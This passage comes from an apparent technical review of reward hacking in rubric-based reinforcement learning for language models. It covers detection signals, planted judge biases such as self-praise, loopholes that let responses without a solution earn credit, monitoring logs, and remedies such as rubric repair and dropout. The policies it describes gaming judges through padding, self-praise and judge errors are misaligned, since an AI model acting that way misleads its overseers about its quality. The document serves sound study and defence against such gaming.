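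The rubric is a useful target because the panel scores the policy's responses much higher when the policy can see the criteria. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's reward for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while responses written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. As long as training teaches the policy to meet the criteria, the responses it writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. They stop becoming more alike once training mainly teaches the policy to exploit the weak judge's mistakes.

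In all four runs, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judge, both peaks came in the middle of training, while the training judge's own reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. The gap and the panel's reward also correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but this is weaker evidence than the timing of the peaks, because two curves that both rise early in training often correlate strongly.

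The gap also identified a good stopping point for larger policies. It peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's reward for the 14-billion-parameter policy and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter one. Across the three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. The panel's reward was so flat near its peak that even the worst choice reduced it only slightly. A developer still has to train past the gap's peak to recognise it.

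The self-internalization gap can't detect an omission in the rubric, because it measures progress towards responses that satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the responses had become worse according to a different evaluation.

### When the rubric leaves something out

For that evaluation, the researchers compared final responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the base model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the figures are 86% and 82%.

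The models judging without the rubric also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the absence criteria to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety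 disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. Average response length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Longer responses also contained more false claims. When the policy satisfied more of the presence criteria for a prompt, its response tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The judges scored correctness by counting errors and gave the lowest score for five or more, so the drop in correctness may come mostly from the policy making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

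Judging without a rubric also favored certain kinds of response. The instructions listed conciseness as one of the five qualities and required judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. They therefore covered much of what the rubrics had left out. The policy improved by one standard and got worse by another that many readers would consider reasonable. No people compared the responses, so the experiment doesn't show which ones patients or doctors would choose.

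The conflict was milder on HealthBench conversations, where the same policy's overall score fell by 0.24 points. Science was also less affected. The overall score there fell by about 0.3 points with the strong judge, compared with 1.7 with the weak judge, so a better judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence on rubric weights is correlational, because they didn't test the effect directly by changing the balance of criteria and training again. They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs, and their reference judges are models that may share faults with the training judges. The best-supported result is the rise in exploitation with the weak judge, which appeared in both domains and at three policy sizes.

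HealthBench scores wouldn't have revealed the omission to a developer. The medical policy trained with the strong judge improved from 21.4% to 31.6% on the benchmark, because HealthBench also gives most of its weight to the presence of content. Detecting an omission requires an evaluation with different criteria.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector found it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with CHERRL, a training environment with a known flaw in its reward. One judge scores the response against a rubric from 0 to 1, and another checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy receives

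$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, so a mediocre response that praises itself earns as much as a perfect one that doesn't.

The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step when two smoothed measures both reach a threshold. One is the average difference between the proxy and clean rewards, and the other is the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature. A difference of 0.10, for example, means the feature appears in 20% of all responses. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step.

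They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts from a dataset called VerInstruct and on HealthBench conversations, with four planted biases in each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
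| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good responses than in others during the first 60 steps. If 10% of good responses and 17% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or 0.54. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good responses. This makes sense, because if responses with the feature have clean scores 0.2 lower, the feature's net benefit is only 0.3 at first. But there were only six runs, and much of the pattern comes from self-praise, which was slow to emerge on both sets of prompts.

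The policy never exploited the friendly closing on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare on those datasets for the policy to find in the time available. A run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no exploitable bias.

Once hacking began, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. In five runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of hacking on the HealthBench word bias from step 133 to step 70, but barely affected how fast the format spread.

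General benchmarks may not reveal the damage from reward hacking. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% after training without a bonus. But its score on Arena-Hard was higher with the bonus, at 10.5% compared with 8.5%.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that a developer can sometimes predict which flaw a policy will exploit. The paper studies judges that accept certain types of response to mathematics problems even though the responses contain no solution. To predict which type the policy would exploit, Lyu, Zhao and Qin multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each type by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per step, a type that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about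 3.1 times per step. A type that makes up 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times.

The type with the highest product spread first in all 12 of the main runs where hacking occurred. The judge's error rate alone identified that type in only 6. Hacking occurred only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted response was often one of the few in its group to earn a reward and so received a large advantage.

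The 1.5-billion-parameter policy at first produced only 19 of these responses in about 175,000 samples, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. The method therefore works for behaviours that a developer already suspects and that the policy already produces. In some runs, the policy later switched from the first type to one that the judge accepted more often, so the forecast needs updating as the policy changes.

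### Searching the logs for the starting point

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It reads prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, but never sees the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, and then measures how often that feature appears at steps in between to narrow down when it began to spread. Across the six hacked runs, its estimates of that point were off by 20 steps on average, and each search cost about 5 cents. Hacking of this kind is easier to see as a change over time than in any one response. A simpler monitor, which read three examples from each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed hacking in three of the six runs.

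The agent could examine the whole run, including late stages in which the feature was everywhere. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can find the starting point afterwards, but not that it can give a warning in time. The researchers report no test on runs without hacking, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

### What to log

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies and recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, because these errors change as the policy does. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. All the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues and in CHERRL used Qwen models too. A developer should therefore compare each measure with its value early in the same run, and not treat an exploitation rate of 39% or 65% as a general threshold.

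At every training step, it makes sense to log:

- the average reward, with each part of it recorded separately, such as the quality score and any length penalty
- the KL divergence per response, the average response length, and the share of responses that reach the length limit
- the share of judge calls that return no readable verdict
- a random sample of complete records, each with the prompt, response, rubric, verdict on every criterion, judge's explanation and final score

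At regular checkpoints, on the same held-out prompts each time:

- the training judge's reward and the panel's reward for the same responses
- the exploitation rate, along with the total weight of wrongly credited criteria
- the self-internalization gap, if the rubrics fit in the policy's instructions
- the share of criteria met, separately for those that reward the presence of something and those that reward its absence
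- a comparison with the starting policy by judges who don't see the rubric, in both orders, with separate scores for correctness, conciseness and relevance
- how often each suspected shortcut appears, both among all responses and among the highest-scoring ones

At the start, middle and end of the run:

- human verdicts on a few hundred criteria, to measure how often the judge and the panel wrongly give or withhold credit
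- notes from people who have read the 50 highest-scoring responses and the 50 whose scores rose most since the last check

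## Reducing reward hacking

A developer who finds reward hacking can fix the rubric, change how the judge applies it, change how the judge's verdicts are converted into a reward, or penalise particular behaviours. The choice depends on whether the problem lies in the judge, the rubric or both.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The response gets full marks under a model-written rubric that checks only the capital. The paper's method, RubricArmor, searches for such gaps in rubrics before training starts.

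An attacker model tries to write a response that satisfies every criterion in the rubric but fails the task, and it also describes the flaw. If the response gets full marks, a quality judge without access to the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

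On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original ones. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a full response, average accuracy was 71.7%, and on one set of chat pairs it fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, below the original rubrics. Repairs based on imagined flaws can penalise good responses.

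The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. A 7-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. This is only indirect evidence of less hacking, because the study didn't track a gold score during training. The method needs several model calls per prompt in each round, but the whole process runs only once, before training. The attacker, quality judge and reviewer all used the same underlying model, so they may miss the same flaws.

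### Separating excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why a rubric has to be most accurate among the highest-scoring responses. Rank the starting policy's responses by proxy reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let $g(u)$ be the gold rank of the response at proxy rank $u$. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so its average gold rank is

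$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With $\beta=0.05$, which gives a divergence of 2.0 nats, 86% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth by proxy reward, and almost none come from the bottom half. If the proxy reverses the order of the best 40% of responses, the policy's win rate against the starting policy approaches 60% as the penalty weakens, compared with 100% for a perfect proxy. Reversing the order of the worst 40% has almost no effect. The derivation assumes that equally good responses get equal proxy scores, so it doesn't cover cases where a judge gives a higher score to the more padded of two equally good answers.

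Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics to better distinguish between the best responses. They collected responses from stronger models and scored them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the two highest-scoring responses and turned the differences into new or sharper criteria. The team used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and measured its win rate against the finished Qwen3-8B model.

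| Training method | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on strong responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Original rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four pairs from a more varied set of models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

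The original rubric had a lower win rate than fine-tuning on strong responses, so a developer who already has such responses should use fine-tuning as a baseline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, which favours policies trained on its criteria. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, there was still a gain, but it was smaller.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

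Fixes made before training have to rely on guesses about what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) instead adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns the differences into weighted criteria. Once duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria are added to the human-written ones. For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide might only require a response to mention that limewater turns milky. If the policy starts adding irrelevant facts about solubility, a comparison can expose this, and a new criterion can reward staying on topic.

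The error in the policy gradient from missing criteria is provably at most proportional to those criteria's total weight. Adding a criterion lowers this bound only if it describes something that matters.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% |
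| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the starting policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Criteria were more useful when they came from comparing responses than from examining them one at a time. But most of the gain in win rate disappears after adjusting for length, so the policy may have learned mainly to write longer answers. The method also takes eight extra model calls per prompt at every step, and the judge has more criteria to check.

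*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports. At each step, a model reads all the responses in the group, including their search results, and writes up to five new criteria. Some reward useful information that the policy has just found, and others penalise unwanted behaviour. The system then drops any of these criteria on which all the responses score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which scores vary most. Criteria written before training stay throughout.

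In a small run on a single prompt asking for a survey paper, some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The model added a criterion against irrelevant code, and such responses became rarer. In longer runs, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. The method doesn't require a strong judge. After 1,000 steps, the average on four benchmarks had risen by 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 mini applied them, and by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B did both.

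Changing the rubric makes the training reward harder to interpret, because a lower reward may only mean that the criteria have become stricter. A developer who changes the rubric also needs a fixed one, kept out of training, to measure progress.

### Making the judge harder to fool

One way to reduce judge errors is to give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy it. For other criteria, a judge reads the response and a written reference but isn't shown the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit a response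 that never gave it.

These precautions were tested on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 faulty ones. The table shows how often the scorer judged criteria correctly in ordinary responses, and how often it wrongly credited two kinds of faulty response.

| Scoring method | Accuracy, ordinary responses | False credit, no final answer | False credit, deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
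| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| No information hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The precautions made almost no difference on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown their value. Even the full method wrongly gave credit to 18% of the attacks, so the policy would still have many errors to exploit.

The method also sets the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Policies trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for both methods.

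### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric and judge unchanged but ignores a new random part of the rubric at each training step. If a rubric has ten criteria and the dropout rate is 50%, the reward uses five of them. The same five apply to every response in a group, so the scores remain comparable. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a list to satisfy "well-organized" then gets no reward for it half the time.

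A calculation shows which responses this affects most. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the response's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. The response's lead over the group is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points in total, one by 4 points on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f=0.5$, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for responses that depend on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

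#### What the experiments measured

They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded responses to prompts from other datasets. The *gold score* is Claude's score, and the *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus the gold score. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge credits but Claude rejects. The table shows percentages for the 8-billion-parameter policy. All except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

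| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gold score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Training reward, full rubric | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 95.7 |

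The policies trained with dropout satisfied the full rubric about as well as those trained without it (last row), which is evidence against slower learning as the reason they showed less hacking after 600 steps. Dropout also gave higher gold scores when the researchers compared runs at the same level of overclaiming. When overclaiming reached 40% in the medical runs, the gold score was 31.3% with 50% dropout and 28.5% without it. In the science runs, at 35% overclaiming, the scores were 52.5% with dropout and 50.8% without it. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the data.

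Dropout reduced the decline in gold score but didn't stop it. On science prompts, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peak without dropout was still about 10 points higher than the late average with dropout, so choosing a checkpoint by its gold score helps more than dropout does. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't run frequent gold evaluations, and it adds no judge calls. Rates of 30 to 50% worked best. At 60%, the gold score on medical prompts fell slightly below the level without dropout. Almost every result comes from one run, and 50% dropout didn't help the smallest policy on medical prompts.

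#### Duplicate criteria and reweighting

Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways. If three criteria reward the same thing, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so it removes all three 50% of the time. It improved the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and all three policy sizes.

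Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. This reduces ties, but the medical gold score fell to 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training, and overclaiming rose to 42.2%. The extra weight may have gone to the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. *DR Tulu* also selects for criteria with varied scores, but only when deciding which newly written ones to keep. Its gains include the benefit of those new criteria, so they don't show that favouring varied scores helps.

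### Ensembles and bounded rewards

Before 2025, most remedies changed the scalar reward model. One was to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three models give a padded response 9, 5 and 4, and a better response 7, 6 and 7. Only the first model scores the padded response higher. The averages are 6.0 and 6.7, and the lowest scores are 4 and 6, so the better response wins by either measure. *Helping or Herding?* (2024) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If every model scores padding too highly, their average will too. Ensembles also take more compute, because every model has to score each response. *WARM* (2024) avoided most of this extra compute by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. Rubric Dropout resembles an ensemble of smaller rubrics, but the same judge applies them all, so they share its mistakes.

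Another older remedy limits how much a very high score can earn. With a reference response $y_0$, the reward can be

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big)$$

A response that beats the reference by 3 points gets a reward of 0.95, and one that beats it by 8 gets 0.9997. The policy therefore gains little reward by pushing the score further, where it is least trustworthy. But GRPO can undo this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses beat the reference by 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 points, their transformed rewards differ by less than 0.0003, yet their advantages range from −1.5 to 1.1. A bounded reward therefore works better when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean.

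Yu and colleagues transform scores for the opposite purpose, to enlarge small differences. If all the responses in a group score above a threshold on a criterion, they stretch the scores to the range 0.5 to 1, so 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.71 and 1. If all the responses score below the threshold, they use the range 0 to 0.5, so that no response in a failing group gets full credit. This method suits scores computed by a program better than scores from a noisy judge, whose errors it would also enlarge.

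### Penalising particular habits

When a developer knows what the policy is doing wrong, a targeted penalty is the most direct remedy. For Beam, Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer, because its judge scored longer responses higher. If the penalty were 0.0005 per word, 500 extra words would lower the reward by 0.25, or one level of a five-level verdict with evenly spaced values.

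A length penalty can make responses too short. When all the responses in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the length penalty, so GRPO trains the policy to shorten answers that may already be brief. Applying the penalty only above a chosen length would prevent this.

Reflection's training data also caused the model to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, because some tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The company added two graders to the reward. One flags unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation, where the model vouches for the quality of its own response. The other flags responses that withhold content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering or by refusing without good reason. The second grader is useful because a policy could otherwise avoid both the length penalty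 and the first grader's flags by saying too little.

Reflection weighted each flag by its precision, the share of flagged responses that people agreed had the problem. The system multiplies the preference reward by a factor from each grader. Suppose people confirm 80% of the flags for follow-up questions and 60% of those for evasive clarification, and each flag reduces the reward by a fraction equal to half its precision. The factors are then 0.6 and 0.7, and a response with a reward of 0.75 and both flags gets $0.75\times0.6\times0.7=0.315$. Weighting by precision reduces the damage that an unreliable flag does to good responses. However, precision doesn't measure how many cases a grader misses, and the policy can still exploit those. Reflection reports that both habits became less common.

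Sometimes a simpler reward is enough to reduce reward hacking. To train Beam to acknowledge gaps in its factual knowledge, Reflection first used five reward levels that distinguished confident from hedged answers. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection replaced the five levels with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and counted hedged answers as declining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the policy has a better than even chance of being right.

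#### Three versions of Beam's training

Reflection compared three versions of its conversation training using Elo ratings from automated comparisons on held-out prompts. In the first, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. The second used stronger judges and better anchor responses, and its rating levelled off early. The third also fixed the reward hacks Reflection had found, and its rating rose throughout training.

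The sequence suggests that a better judge can prevent a collapse without producing steady progress. But each version changed several things at once, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Reflection also improved Beam's fine-tuning during development, which raised the rating before reinforcement learning by about 100 points.

### Each penalty is also a proxy

Each new penalty can give the policy something else to exploit. A policy that loses reward for ending a response with a question could write "Tell me your budget and I'll narrow this down" instead. A length penalty could teach it to leave out a necessary warning. Each of these exploits could require another penalty, and this could go on indefinitely.

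Reflection's main safeguard is evidence that isn't part of the reward. People regularly rated Beam's latest responses and could notice a new habit even if no grader was looking for it. This works best for common habits. A problem that affects 1% of responses has an 8% chance of not appearing in a round of 250, and raters may overlook a handful of cases. Raters can also share the judge's preferences, such as a preference for confident answers.

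A separate judge can check whether a response does what the user wanted. In Beam's instruction-following training, a program checked formal requirements such as length or required words. Training with the program alone led the model to avoid the underlying task, so Reflection added a judge that decides whether the response addresses the request. A response earns a reward only if it passes both checks, which rules out the simplest shortcuts. But because the judge is now part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its errors too. Human ratings remain a more independent check as long as developers don't train on them directly. Once developers use the ratings to adjust a penalty, they need new ratings to see whether the adjustment worked.

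### Remedies tested together

Beam's final training used the broadest combination of methods, with the length penalty, both graders, stronger judges and improved anchors. Reflection doesn't report testing each part separately. Yu and colleagues measured how program checks and hidden information affect false credit, but they compared trained policies only with and without the whole method. *Rubric Armor* compared its method with the one from *Chasing the Tail* instead of using that one as a first step. The paper describes RubricArmor as complementary to Rubric Dropout and to rubrics that change during training, but doesn't test it with either.

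Some remedies could interfere with each other. Dropout sometimes removes an essential safety criterion, and an unsafe response can then earn full reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tried it. Dropout also makes an all-or-nothing reward much easier to earn. A policy that meets each of 22 criteria 80% of the time, independently, passes all 22 in 0.7% of responses but a random 11 in 8.6%. This could help early in training, when almost every response fails, but later it would reward incomplete answers. To test whether two remedies work together, a developer needs four runs (neither remedy, each alone, and both) and should compare their gold scores at the same divergence from the reference policy.

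## Comparing the trained policy with baselines

A higher gold score shows that a policy has improved, but not that the reward model caused the improvement. The policy might have improved as much by imitating good answers, or by training on a simpler scorer or even on rewards that contain no information about quality. A developer can test these possibilities by comparing the policy with several baselines.

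| Baseline | What a clear win over it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| The starting model | Training had no effect or did harm |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts | Imitating good answers would have been enough |
| Best-of-n from the starting model, same scorer | Selecting among the starting model's responses would have been enough |
| DPO with the same scorer | A fixed set of scored pairs would have been enough |
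| The same algorithm with another reward model | Any reasonable reward model would have done as well |
| The same algorithm with a random or format-only reward | The gain has little to do with the quality of responses |

A developer also has to tune the baselines as carefully as the new method. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs scores about 1.5 points above the average, even if their different settings have no effect.

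Losing to a baseline doesn't always make training pointless. A policy that only matches best-of-16 still needs one response per request instead of 16.

### Measuring the starting model

Researchers often get the comparison with the starting model wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured starting model. Likely causes include unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits, and programs that failed to find the answer in a response. Training can then raise the score by teaching the policy the expected answer format, which a better prompt would have achieved without training. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples,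 so this comparison isn't perfectly fair to the papers.

Copying a baseline's score from another paper is also risky. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a published score of 78.1 on InFoBench, but Jiang and colleagues got 76.0 when they reran the test. For the policy that Viswanathan and colleagues trained with checklists, the published score was 84.1 and the reproduced one 81.5. Jiang and colleagues' DPO policy scored 83.6, which is below the checklist-trained policy's published score but above its reproduced one.

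### Rubric-ARROW's policies

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO using several reward models, including their own Rubric-ARROW, which consists of a rubric writer and a judge. In the table, the IFEval column averages four versions of the test's accuracy measure, and the last column weights IFEval and AlpacaEval equally. RIFL is He and colleagues' rubric method.

| Reward model used with GRPO | IFEval | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
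|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Skywork scalar model | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW before its own reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

Rubric-ARROW raised the average by 9.3 points. Skywork, an existing scalar model, raised it by 6.9, about three quarters as much, so the new reward model's advantage is 2.4 points. The alternating training of the rubric writer and judge accounts for 1.8 points. More than 80% of the gain in the average comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the winner, and less than 20% from IFEval, where a program checks whether the instructions were followed. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins for these policies, so the differences between reward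 models are much less certain than the gain over the starting model.

### Length-controlled win rates

The RM-R1 policy had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but after length control it trailed the Rubric-ARROW policy by 6.6 points. Length control estimates how often a policy would win if its responses were as long as the reference responses. In simplified form, it fits this model to the judge's verdicts:

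$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(\theta+\gamma z)$$

Here $z$ is how much longer the policy's response is than the reference response, $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the verdict, and $\theta$ is the policy's advantage at equal length. The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction with $z=0$. AlpacaEval's version also accounts for the difficulty of each prompt.

Suppose a policy's responses are much longer than the reference on 60% of prompts and equally long on the rest. It wins 60% of the time on the first group and 43% on the second. Its raw win rate is $0.6\times0.60+0.4\times0.43=53.2\%$, but its length-controlled win rate is 43%. These numbers are invented, though the two overall win rates are close to the RM-R1 policy's actual results.

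Compared with the starting model, the RM-R1 policy gained 19.7 points in raw win rate but only 6.5 after length control. The Rubric-ARROW policy gained 17.4 points before length control and 13.1 after. Most of the RM-R1 policy's raw gain on this test was therefore associated with longer responses.

Human votes need a similar correction, because people also tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) adds terms for such features to the Bradley–Terry model when rating language models from human votes. The public leaderboard Arena.ai has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

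Length control can overcorrect, since an extra paragraph sometimes contains what the user needed. It can also miss other superficial features, such as headings. A developer should report the raw and length-controlled win rates along with the average response length, and have people read some of the longest responses.

### Fine-tuning, DPO and best-of-n

Jiang and colleagues also compared policies trained without online reinforcement learning. They took most of these results from earlier papers.

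| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 36.2 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's responses | 69.8 | 33.3 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback (a dataset of AI ratings) | 74.6 | 38.7 |
| DPO, judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 33.4 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 76.0 | 38.1 |
| DPO, Skywork | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| DPO, checklists | 78.6 | 37.1 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 45.7 |

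Four of the six DPO policies followed instructions less well than the starting model, although three of those four improved on AlpacaEval. Reporting only AlpacaEval results, or comparing the DPO policies only with one another, would have hidden this decline.

Fine-tuning on another model's responses lowered both scores. Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence that training helped, since the original model also beats it. In *Chasing the Tail*, by contrast, fine-tuning a base model on strong responses beat reinforcement learning with the original rubrics. Fine-tuning may help less here because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has already had extensive post-training.

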